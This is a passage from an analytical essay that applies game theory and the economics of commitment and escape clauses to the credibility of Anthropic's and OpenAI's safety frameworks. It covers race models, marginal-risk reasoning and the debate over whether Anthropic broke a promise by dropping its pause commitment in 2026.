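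In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A developer that ties its hands similarly runs a greater risk of being stuck with a pause that turns out to be a mistake, which is what Karnofsky worries about.

Fearon also found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model seems plausible but doesn't operate in every real case. So a public commitment doesn't prove that its author has worked out what they would have to give up to keep it.

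There is some evidence that people read such signals as the theory predicts. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Both tying hands and sinking costs affected how resolved these politicians judged a leader to be, and members of the public responded too. The experiment measured what people concluded from the signals, not whether leaders who send them keep their word.

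### Costly signals from AI companies

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applied these ideas to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. They described four kinds of costly signal:

- **Tying hands** means making a commitment in front of an audience, such as a public promise to test and evaluate models.
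- **Sunk costs** fall at the outset, as with a large investment in testing facilities or a requirement to license algorithms.
- **Installment costs** fall later, as with continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for how data centres use their chips.
- **Reducible costs** also fall at the outset, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does. An example is investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

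CSET defined a costly signal as one whose sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands much better than sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. A safety framework involves both. Its promises tie the developer's hands to the extent that somebody will punish it for backing down, and the staff and equipment the framework requires are mostly sunk costs.

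One of the brief's case studies compares how two companies tried to signal that they were responsible. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers liked it, but CSET judged it less successful as a broader signal because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among competitors. Google, for example, had created a fast track through its own review process. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. CSET classified the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and thought it made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

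Giving up revenue is better evidence of caution than publishing a document. But Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back was evidence about its character at that time, when it was a small company with little revenue to protect. The decision added no penalty for releasing a later model too soon. CSET warned that commercial actors may think about the costs of signals differently from governments, and a company's view of those costs can change as it grows.

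### How competition raises the temptation

The invented developer faced a temptation of 5. In practice, the size of the temptation depends heavily on what competitors are doing. Suppose a pause would last two months and the developer would lose 1 unit a month in sales. A rival might also take the lead during the pause, in which case the developer would lose another 10 units.

If the chance of losing the lead is 10 percent, the temptation is 2 + 1 = 3. At 30 percent it is 2 + 3 = 5, as in the table. At 70 percent, with a rival about to release a model just as good, it is 2 + 7 = 9. If the penalty for breaking a promise is 6, the promise is credible in the first two cases but not in the third. A promise can therefore lose its credibility as the risk of losing the lead rises, even if its terms and the developer's values stay the same.

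A temptation of 9 is also more than the 8 units the developer gains from being believed, so a self-interested developer wouldn't want to make the promise, however well it could bind itself. Competition can therefore lead a developer to break its promise or to withdraw it beforehand.

The same arithmetic helps explain why pause commitments were easy to make in 2023. A developer that saw only a one in ten chance of ever reaching a threshold unprepared, with a temptation of 5 if it did, was giving up half a unit on average, and it benefited from being believed straight away. As the threshold gets closer, the developer becomes more likely to have to pause, and it may also lose more by pausing. If developers or governments want a penalty that will still deter a developer from breaking its commitment at the threshold, they need to base its size on the competition they expect then, which will probably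 be fiercer than when the developer signs.

### What if only one developer keeps its promise?

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 is that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace. This concern is separate from temptation, because even a developer that had fully solved the problem of temptation could do harm by keeping its promise. The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable regardless of what others did, but Anthropic believes the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society.

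This objection is serious, and a larger *c* doesn't resolve it. Even a company with entirely good motives would have to ask whether its pause made the world safer. The answer depends on how far behind the other developers are, how much worse their safeguards are, and whether a visible pause would embarrass them or their governments into doing more. A developer with a six-month lead can pause for three months and still be ahead, but one that is level with a reckless competitor may fall behind without making the world any safer.

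There are two separate problems. A developer has to be able to bind itself, or nobody can rely on what it says. Developers also have to coordinate, or the restraint of one may be wasted. Anthropic's objection concerns coordination. It is a good reason to doubt *unconditional* promises but a weak reason to make promises easy to revise, because a developer could promise to pause if its rivals do and make that promise very hard to change.

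Coordination depends on binding commitments. Two developers might each be willing to pause if the other did, but if each suspects that the other will quietly resume after a month, neither will stop. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage includes competitors among those who would benefit from credible signals of safety, since they want to know that others are taking precautions and that they needn't cut corners to keep up. A rival that can't trust a developer's promise has a reason to race, which then makes the promise look naive.

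Anthropic did include conditional promises in an appendix to version 3.0. They cover three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
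- If there is strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay if it must.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

These are sensible responses to the coordination problem, and the first two contain real commitments to delay. But the second takes effect only if every relevant competitor qualifies. If four competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of qualifying, the chance that all four would qualify is about 41 percent. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and says it will often lack the information to tell.

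The appendix does little to bind Anthropic, because it is part of the same policy and Anthropic can amend it by the same procedure as the rest. A competitor deciding whether to rely on it would have to ask what Anthropic would lose by changing its mind, and could look to Anthropic's change of position in February 2026 as a recent example.

Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide which of their safety arguments are good enough. An outside body could hold each developer to its commitments and assure the others that it had done so. Until such a body exists, one developer has to commit first, and competitors seem to have little reason to follow a developer that can abandon its commitment whenever it likes.

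### Promises in a model of an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a formal model to test whether voluntary promises would help in a race. The model is based on evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy successful strategies.

Two developers race over many rounds. A developer that works safely pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. One that works unsafely pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, *s*. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, and they share it if they finish together. An unsafe developer suffers a disaster with probability *p* and loses everything it has gained.

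When the prize is much larger than everything else, the outcome depends on how many times as fast an unsafe developer is as a safe one (*s*) and the chance that an unsafe developer loses the prize (*p*). Two unsafe developers finish sooner than two safe ones, but as a pair they do worse if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. If an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, this threshold is about 33 percent.

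Yet unsafe work can spread even when the risk is higher than that. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, where a safe developer would win half and nothing. Added across the two kinds of rival, the unsafe developer's winnings are three times as large, so safe work has the advantage only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the developers would be better off if both worked safely, but each is drawn toward working unsafely.

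Han and colleagues then let each developer offer, before the race, to work safely. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Developers that refuse to commit face no punishment.

With these promises available, developers in the middle range cut corners less than they did when the model had only punishment. Developers also remained free to take low risks. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not a developer had promised to avoid it, had suppressed risks that developers as a group were better off taking.

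The most successful strategy in the lower part of the middle range of risk is directly relevant to Anthropic's objection. A developer using it offers to commit, works safely if its rival also commits, and punishes a rival that cheats. If the rival refuses to commit, the developer works unsafely, so the rival gains no advantage by refusing. Developers that worked safely regardless of what their rivals did became dominant only at higher levels of risk.

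The size of the penalty also mattered. In the main runs, unsafe developers moved at a speed of 1.5 and cheats lost 1 of that, which made cheats slower than safe developers. When an institution took away only 0.5, cheats still moved as fast as safe developers and avoided the cost of safe work, and the results in the middle range were weaker. Some cheats also survived when punishing a rival slowed the punisher as much as the rival. Both results fit the condition that a promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than the gain.

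The model leaves out several things that matter for safety frameworks, including harm to outsiders. A disaster in the model hurts only the developer that took the risk, and Han and colleagues measure the benefit to society by the racers' earnings. With their numbers, unsafe work counts as better for society whenever the risk of disaster is below one in three. That threshold may be reasonable when a start-up can ruin only itself, but not when an accident could kill thousands of bystanders. If the model counted that harm, unsafe work would be the best choice much less often, and the case for rules that apply to everyone would be stronger than the paper suggests.

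Each developer in the model also works either safely or unsafely in every round, apart from choosing at the start how to respond to its rival's promise, whereas a pause commitment concerns one very expensive decision late in the race. Developers in the model can't revise a promise after making it, so the model can show what binding promises achieve but not how to stop developers from revising them.

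Later work on the same race examined how connections between developers affect the result. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), the conflict between private and collective interests is much weaker when some racers have far more connections and influence than others, which reduces the need for regulation. This probably offers little reassurance here, because the leading AI developers are a handful of large companies that all watch one another closely.

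Enforcement is the hardest part of the model to reproduce, because a real developer can't slow down a rival for breaking its word. Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts or damaging the violator's reputation instead. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's is a contract with a competitor, so if one company weakens its promises, the other can't penalize it and may feel freer to weaken its own.

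## Can an escape clause keep a commitment both flexible and credible?

A developer could write an escape clause into its commitment from the start, stating when it may set the commitment aside and, if the clause is well designed, what penalty it will face for doing so. Governments have long used such clauses in monetary policy and trade, and economists have worked out when they help. That depends largely on the penalty, which has to be severe enough that nobody uses the clause for convenience, but mild enough that people do use it when following the rule would cause real harm.

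### Overruling a central bank

A government may be tempted to let inflation rise, for example to create jobs before an election. It can guard against this by handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. But such a banker will also do too little when a severe shock hits and looser policy would help.

In a 1992 article, "Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy", the political economist Susanne Lohmann let the government overrule or dismiss the banker at a political cost, *c*. The government then follows a simple rule:

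overrule the banker only if (gain from overruling) > *c*

After an ordinary shock, the government's gain from dismissing the banker is smaller than *c*, the cost of dismissal, so the banker can keep inflation low. After an extreme shock the gain would be larger than *c*, so the banker anticipates dismissal and gives way just enough that it is no longer worth the cost. The best value of *c* lies between zero, which would give the government full discretion, and infinity, which would mean the banker never had to give way.

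Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, points out that the government in this model never dismisses the banker, but the possibility of dismissal still changes what the banker does. An escape clause that nobody has used may therefore still have had an effect.

Lohmann also explains where the penalty comes from. A government can abolish by decree whatever it created by decree, so an institution restrains the government only if some audience will punish interference. Ideally this audience would punish unjustified departures from the rule and excuse justified ones. Every year from 1973, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a money supply target, which it regularly missed. It explained the misses to a small audience of specialists who understood the reasons, and its reputation did not suffer.

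In Lohmann's account, specialists can make fine distinctions but can't do much to punish a broken commitment, while voters can punish one severely but won't follow a complicated excuse. Safety frameworks have much the same problem. METR can tell a better biology test from a weaker one, but it can't take away a developer's customers. Customers and voters could do a developer great harm, but most of them would struggle to tell a justified exception from a convenient one. Lohmann's answer is to combine several audiences that watch different things. This worked for the Bundesbank partly because Germany's regional governments had their own reasons to defend it.

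### Escape clauses in trade agreements

A government that promises to keep tariffs low doesn't know which of its industries will later get into trouble and demand protection. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied this problem in a 2001 article, "The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions". In their model, a government under unusual pressure can raise its tariffs for a while if it pays a price that the parties agreed on in advance. Put simply, the price has to satisfy:

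gain from protection in ordinary times < price of escaping < cost of wrecking the agreement

If the penalty for using an escape clause is too low, governments use it all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure will abandon the agreement altogether. Rosendorff and Milner also found that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach. In their model, the international body mainly confirms that a government which used the clause has incurred the penalty, and doesn't have to force it to do so.

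The upper limit on the penalty for using an escape clause is a problem for safety frameworks. If a developer can easily rewrite its whole policy, it will never accept a penalty more burdensome than the rewrite, however carefully that penalty was set.

### Limiting choices instead of pricing them

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. She would like to restrict her later choices, but she also expects to learn something useful before she makes them that nobody else can check, such as how badly she needs the money.

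When the time comes, she will choose whatever gives her the most of:

θ × (value of spending now) + β × (value of saving)

Here θ measures her need for money now, and β, which is at most 1, measures how well she resists temptation. Planning ahead, she would use the same formula without β. Suppose that her need will turn out to be either low (θ<sub>L</sub>) or high (θ<sub>H</sub>). She should then leave herself some freedom only if:

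β > θ<sub>L</sub> / θ<sub>H</sub>

If her high need is 1.5 times her low need, the ratio is about 0.67. With a β of 0.8, she should let herself spend more when her need is high, but with a β of 0.5 she would be too eager to claim a high need and does better by saving the same amount in both cases. Strong temptation therefore favors a rigid rule, unless circumstances vary so much that the rule would often be badly wrong.

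When a person's need to spend can take many values, Amador and colleagues found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Anyone who wants to spend more than the greatest possible need would justify is giving in to temptation, so refusing them loses nothing. Under a further condition on how needs vary, no other restriction is needed. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a minimum set of safeguards that it keeps whatever happens, with freedom to choose above that level.

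Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of this work by showing that, with two levels of need, the best arrangement sometimes requires a penalty that destroys money. The original paper had concluded that it never does. Many savings accounts charge such a penalty for early withdrawal, and Ambrus and Egorov cite evidence that people who withdraw early often do so because they urgently need cash. The penalty works much like the penalty for overruling Lohmann's central banker.

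These arrangements are all substitutes for checking the facts. Amador and colleagues note that if an outsider could verify the saver's need, the saver could sign a contract that allowed extra spending exactly when the need was real, and would not have to choose between commitment and flexibility. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied the case where an outsider can check, but at a cost. If an audit is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. People may do as they like up to the limit, and someone for whom the limit is badly wrong can request an audit and then take the action the facts justify.

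### Pricing the escape from a pause

In an invented example, a developer has promised to pause if a model reaches a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready. In 80 percent of such cases the rule fits, and pausing leaves society 10 units better off than proceeding. In the other 20 percent the rule doesn't fit, perhaps because a reckless competitor would take the lead, and pausing leaves society 15 units worse off. The developer would gain 5 units by proceeding when the rule fits and 12 when it doesn't.

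| Arrangement | Rule fits (80%) | Rule doesn't fit (20%) | Average value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | Pauses, +10 | Pauses, −15 | 5 |
| Full discretion | Proceeds, 0 | Proceeds, 0 | 0 |
| Override that costs the developer 8 | Pauses, +10 | Proceeds, 0 | 8 |
| The same override, after competition raises the first temptation from 5 to 9 | Proceeds, 0 | Proceeds, 0 | 0 |

The rigid rule yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. With the override, the developer will give up 8 to gain 12 but not to gain 5, so it uses the override only when it should. Society then gets 0.8 × 10 = 8.

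The rigid rule is better than discretion only if it fits often enough. If *q* is the chance that it doesn't fit, the rule yields 10 × (1 − *q*) − 15 × *q*, which falls below zero once *q* passes 0.4. Someone who thinks that rules written in 2023 had an even chance of being wrong should therefore prefer discretion to a rigid rule. The override would still be better than both, as long as the temptations stayed at 5 and 12.

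The table assumes that the override cost goes to someone else, as when the developer pays 8 units into a public fund, so society loses nothing. If the cost is wasted instead, society loses 8 units in a fifth of cases, or 1.6 on average, and the override yields 6.4, which is still better than the rigid rule. In the last row, however, society would lose 8 units every time, and full discretion would be better.

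Once competition has raised the first temptation to 9, the override cost has to be between 9 and 12 to work. If that temptation rises above 12 while the other stays the same, no single override cost will work. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the developer's temptation stays at 5 if competitors expect it to pause, because they feel no need to hurry, but rises to 9 if they expect it to override, because they start to race. With an override cost of 8, the developer will do whichever they expect. Currency pegs can collapse in a similar way, when traders who expect a devaluation make the peg so painful to defend that the government abandons it.

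A more basic difficulty is that the override works only because the developer is more tempted to use it when the rule doesn't fit. If the 5 and the 12 were swapped, the developer would override when a pause would do good and pause when it would do harm, for an average of −3. AI developers' situation is probably somewhere between the two. When a reckless competitor is close behind, a pause harms the developer and perhaps society as well. When the competitor is careful, a pause harms the developer just as much, but society would lose much less if that competitor took the lead. A penalty for overriding can't separate these two cases, so somebody has to examine the competitor's safeguards.

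If an outside judge could do this and the developer had to obey the judge's decisions, the judge would allow an exception only when the rule didn't fit. Society would then get 8 units, minus whatever the inquiries used up, however strong the temptation became. If each inquiry used up 2 units, society would be left with 7.6.

### The clauses that developers have written

Anthropic and OpenAI have published four provisions that make their safeguards depend on what others do. The table shows who decides whether each provision applies, whether outsiders could check, what the developer must do if it uses the provision, and whether it has publicly used it.

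| Provision | Who decides | Could outsiders check? | What using it costs | Publicly used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: extreme emergency | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Partly | Consultation, and a public explanation where possible | No known use |
| Anthropic, 2024: reckless competitor | Anthropic | Sometimes, for released models | Admitting the overall risk and lobbying for regulation | No known use |
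| OpenAI, 2025: competitor without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | Sometimes, for released models | A public announcement, and safeguards that stay above the competitor's | No known use |
| Anthropic, 2026: appendix on competitors | Anthropic | Rarely | Nothing, because Anthropic may proceed unless a scenario applies | No known use |

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. For example, a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, might be scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and AI would help defend against it. Anthropic said it would loosen them only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

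Consulting a government is weaker than needing its permission, but no later clause gives an outsider even that much of a role. The exception was also so narrow that a commercial competitor selling a dangerous model with weak safeguards would probably not have qualified. The 2023 policy was therefore close to a rigid rule in the situation that later worried Anthropic most.

In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

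This clause covered a more likely problem than the emergency exception did, but it was much easier to use. Anthropic no longer had to consult anyone. Lobbying for regulation costs money, but Anthropic already favoured regulation, so lobbying was a small burden compared with months of delay. The clause also set no minimum for the safeguards that would remain.

The trigger would have been hard to judge even in good faith. Anthropic had trouble telling when its own models had crossed a threshold, and it knew far less about a competitor's models. Outsiders could have tested a competitor's model after its release, but they would have had no way to check a claim that an unreleased model was about to cross a threshold.

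**OpenAI's four conditions.** In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer produced a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
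- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this claim.

This is the best-drafted of the four provisions. OpenAI can't act on a forecast, because the competitor must already have developed or released the system. The public announcement would alert anyone who might want to punish an unjustified exception. The last condition sets a minimum, as the work on savings recommends, although the competitor determines how low it is.

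But OpenAI's leadership decides whether the conditions hold, although the board can reverse that decision. The clause also covers competitors' systems still in development, which outsiders can't see. When OpenAI announced the framework, it mentioned only systems that another developer releases.

The clause might even apply to the requirement to halt development at the Critical level, because it lets OpenAI change "the level of safeguards that we require" in the relevant area, and the framework lists the halt in a column of safeguard guidelines. It is unclear whether OpenAI intended this. If it did, OpenAI could set aside the firmest rule in the document because a competitor had been reckless.

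Another part of the same framework lets OpenAI take competitors' behaviour into account without meeting the four conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". If competitors have already released dangerous models, the group could conclude that fairly modest safeguards are enough for OpenAI's model. This would count as an ordinary decision that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal the comparison, but it may summarise or redact what it publishes.

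When OpenAI released Astra, it said that the safeguards were sufficient and did not claim an exception. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the baseline from other models contributed to that judgment.

In version 3.0, Anthropic reversed the default. It may now proceed without the recommended safeguards unless the evidence shows that one of the scenarios in its appendix on competitors applies, such as Anthropic having a clear lead.

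The default matters a great deal because, as Anthropic admits, it will often lack the evidence to tell whether a trigger has been met. That uncertainty would have counted against loosening under the 2024 footnote, but it counts against a delay under the appendix, because the 2026 policy makes the commitment to delay depend on a trigger, rather than the escape from it.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead is also easier to leave than to enter, because it takes "clear evidence" of a lead to start it but only a change of belief to end it. Delay shrinks the lead, so if Anthropic were five months ahead and considered anything under two months insignificant, the promise could hold it back for about three months, whether or not the safeguards were ready by then. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid losing the lead, but it gives a developer no extra time for a model that takes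 longer to make safe.

Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and Anthropic kept this wording in version 3.4. The wording describes an intention but sets no condition that an outsider could hold the company to.

The first two scenarios concern models that cross the AI research threshold. They may have become relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold. To apply the first, Anthropic would have to judge whether any competitor would soon meet it too. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it thinks either scenario applies.

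No developer is known to have used any of these provisions, but that doesn't show whether they worked. Lohmann's central banker adjusts so that the government never has to use its power, and perhaps developers have kept each other careful in a similar way. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI have had easier ways to gain the same freedom. They could revise a threshold, judge their safeguards sufficient, or replace the policy. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, giving up its old safeguard requirements for future models without invoking the footnote.

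### How marginal risk lets everyone point at everyone else

Most of these provisions rely on marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what other developers already create. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may well be unavoidable for Anthropic, since it can't make OpenAI stop. But OpenAI is in the same position, and each company's models are part of the risk the other calls unavoidable.

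The reasoning is sound for some decisions. If anyone can download a model that gives good advice on making a weapon, another developer protects very few people by blocking the same advice, and the block may do nothing except annoy legitimate researchers.

The trouble comes when every developer reasons this way. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models. If all three use strong safeguards, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent. If one doesn't, the chance is 10 percent, because a terrorist needs only one unprotected model. A second unprotected model raises it to 11 percent, and a third to 12.

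When all three developers are unprotected, each can truthfully say that it adds only 1 percentage point of risk, because improving alone would lower the risk only from 12 percent to 11. These contributions add up to 3 points, but the risk would fall by 11 points if all three improved. The developers' separate estimates therefore leave out 8 points of the reduction they could achieve together.

Developers can reach this position even if none would have released an unprotected model first. The first release adds 9 points, which is hard to excuse. But the 2024 footnote also counted competitors that were about to pass a threshold. Two developers with that clause could each expect the other to release first and conclude that their own release would add only a point. Both would then release, which would make both forecasts look correct.

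OpenAI's clause blocks this route by requiring confirmation that the competitor has already acted. Its other conditions protect less than they appear to. Once one unprotected model exists, a developer can argue that lowering its own safeguards doesn't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, since the increase is only one point. A promise to stay above the competitor's safeguards also allows a large reduction. On an invented scale of 0 to 10 for safeguards, a developer at 9 could move to 4 after a competitor released a model at 3. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all end up just above the least careful one, and the clause wouldn't make them raise their safeguards again.

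Both companies avoid part of the problem by using a fixed comparison when they decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for novel weapons considers which experts a team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's new model therefore can't make a developer's own model count as less dangerous. The companies use a moving comparison only when they choose their safeguards or decide whether to proceed.

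Anthropic has attached some costs to using the argument. If it determines that the industry's systems pose a high absolute risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, its Risk Report must also cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how this comparison affected its risk assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

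If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is a better check than any in the 2024 footnote because people outside management have to agree. But Anthropic decides whether the absolute risk is high and whether the argument played a major role. The board and the trust also see only one company's case. In the invented example, they could verify every number in the report, agree that Anthropic's share was one point, and approve it, while the boards of the other two developers did the same.

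## Did Anthropic break a promise when it dropped its pause commitment?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 by replacing the whole policy, which its board had the power to do. Few critics accused it of failing to follow the procedure for changing the policy, but many were angry because they believed it had promised more than to follow the policy until it wrote a new one.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise is easy to confuse with whether it was right to drop the commitment or whether anyone was relying on it. A company can break a promise even if it was right to abandon it, and even if nobody was relying on it. Some of the best-informed critics complain about what Anthropic had led people to expect, without defending the old rule itself.

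### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

The first policy reads like a promise in several places besides its bold sentence about pausing. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. In its statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", so it did not present its restraint as dependent on competitors' actions.

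One early reader noticed that Anthropic had committed to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment, which could mean delaying a release while training continued. The rest of the policy rules this out, because Anthropic separately committed to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the containment measures, which were mostly about security.

Anthropic also said from the start that it would update the policy, but it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or slightly modifying the tests as it learned more. The only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would not drop its pause commitment because of ordinary competition.

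A footnote supports the same conclusion. Anthropic measured a model's danger against existing dangers, but it left other companies' language models out of that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that a catastrophic risk from those models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one. The footnote was about classifying models rather than pausing, but its principle is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind version 3.0.

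Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's policy always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. That fairly describes the footnote on reckless competitors that Anthropic added in October 2024, but not the much narrower emergency exception of 2023.

The promise in force in February 2026 was therefore weaker than the original. Williams and Freund note that the 2024 footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change went well beyond that condition. The footnote applied only if a competitor was being reckless and Anthropic would add only a small risk. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may go ahead even if it reaches a threshold first and adds a lot of risk.

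### What employees said about it

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic research scientist who had helped draft the policy, defended it in a 2023 post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. When a critic complained online that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the bold sentence. He called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

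Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took the critic's side. He thought the security requirements were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so he couldn't see how they would ever stop the company. Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the requirements would. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and Mowshowitz reports that by April 2026 the market's estimate was about zero.

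So the text alone had not convinced Habryka, and his later complaint rests on private conversations. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He had been asking about what he saw as a broken earlier promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. The employees disputed that promise but told him the policy was an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models against state-backed hackers.

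This is one person's memory of private conversations, but people at Anthropic support the general picture. Drake Thomas, an employee, wrote that much of the first policy and many of his colleagues in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than version 3.0 does. He called this poor judgement and counted himself among those at fault. Karnofsky also accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, and says the company is responsible for that impression.

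Hubinger says critics have misread his 2023 comment. He was responding to a claim that the conditions for a pause were unclear, and he said that they were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. He also says he always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. He now considers that outcome extremely unlikely, so he thinks people should expect less from the policies.

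Thomas agrees that the comment is a poor example of the wider problem, and Hubinger's reading of the part that critics usually quote is fair. But in the same exchange, Hubinger told Habryka that Anthropic had already committed to a pause in some circumstances, which is a claim about more than clarity. Habryka objects that if Anthropic's leaders can change the conditions whenever they dislike the result, a pause really depends on whether they think it is a good idea, a condition Anthropic had not written down.

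### What Karnofsky expected

Karnofsky says he always expected large changes to safety policies, because other big projects he had worked on ended up almost unrecognisable. He would never have agreed that only the details would change. He also says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards, build agreement about the risks, and give regulators tested practices they could require of everyone.

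His earlier writing mostly supports his account. In 2023 he argued that broad agreement on conditional pauses would make good regulation easier to achieve. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause that would apply if a developer that ignored them was close to building more capable models. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent and directs his complaint at other employees.

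But Karnofsky was not working at Anthropic when it published the first policy, and his expectations don't determine what the company promised. Readers could rely only on what Anthropic published and what its staff told them.

On this evidence, Anthropic broke a promise, although it didn't break its own rules. It had told readers to expect mostly small adjustments, then removed the commitment it had once called perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. It did so before any pause was due, which counts in its favour. Someone who promises in March to help a friend move house in June, and cancels in April, has still gone back on his word, though he has behaved better than someone who doesn't turn up.

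### What is a commitment?

Thomas would dispute this verdict, or at least its wording. He says no version of the policy made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend. He thinks Anthropic does what its current policy says, and that people should criticise it loudly when it doesn't. But he thinks almost nobody should make commitments that hold forever, or read Anthropic's that way. On this view, a commitment is like a law, which people must obey until the legislature repeals it.

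Companies can change most of their policies. A shop that offers refunds within 30 days can withdraw the offer tomorrow, but it would normally still give refunds to customers who bought something while the offer stood. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment had no similar protection. The commitment would have been useful to her only if it had lasted until a pause was needed.

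Habryka thinks the honest word for such a policy is "intends", and Mowshowitz agrees. Version 3.0 still uses a stronger word, referring to Anthropic's "governance commitments". After the change, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, "we are committed to doing as well or better".

Kaplan also denied that the company had made a U-turn. He said unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". But in 2023 Anthropic had told the British government that it was acting unilaterally, so at least its public position had reversed. The philosopher Robert Long thinks the disagreement is largely about words. He adds that someone who had called the policy a commitment should have fought the change, or should now say openly that the company decided to break that commitment.

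### Critics who would not have kept the old rule

Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic is trying to do, and said Anthropic was right to abandon it. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because of the policy. He thinks stopping for that reason would make Anthropic look like a company that had accidentally committed itself to dropping out of the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back. He also thinks people should hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its promise.

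Mowshowitz takes much the same position. He says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to carry out a pause that makes no sense just because it committed to one. He thanks the company for admitting in advance that it wasn't going to keep its promises. But he maintains that it "importantly broke promises", and that having a good reason doesn't spare it the consequences.

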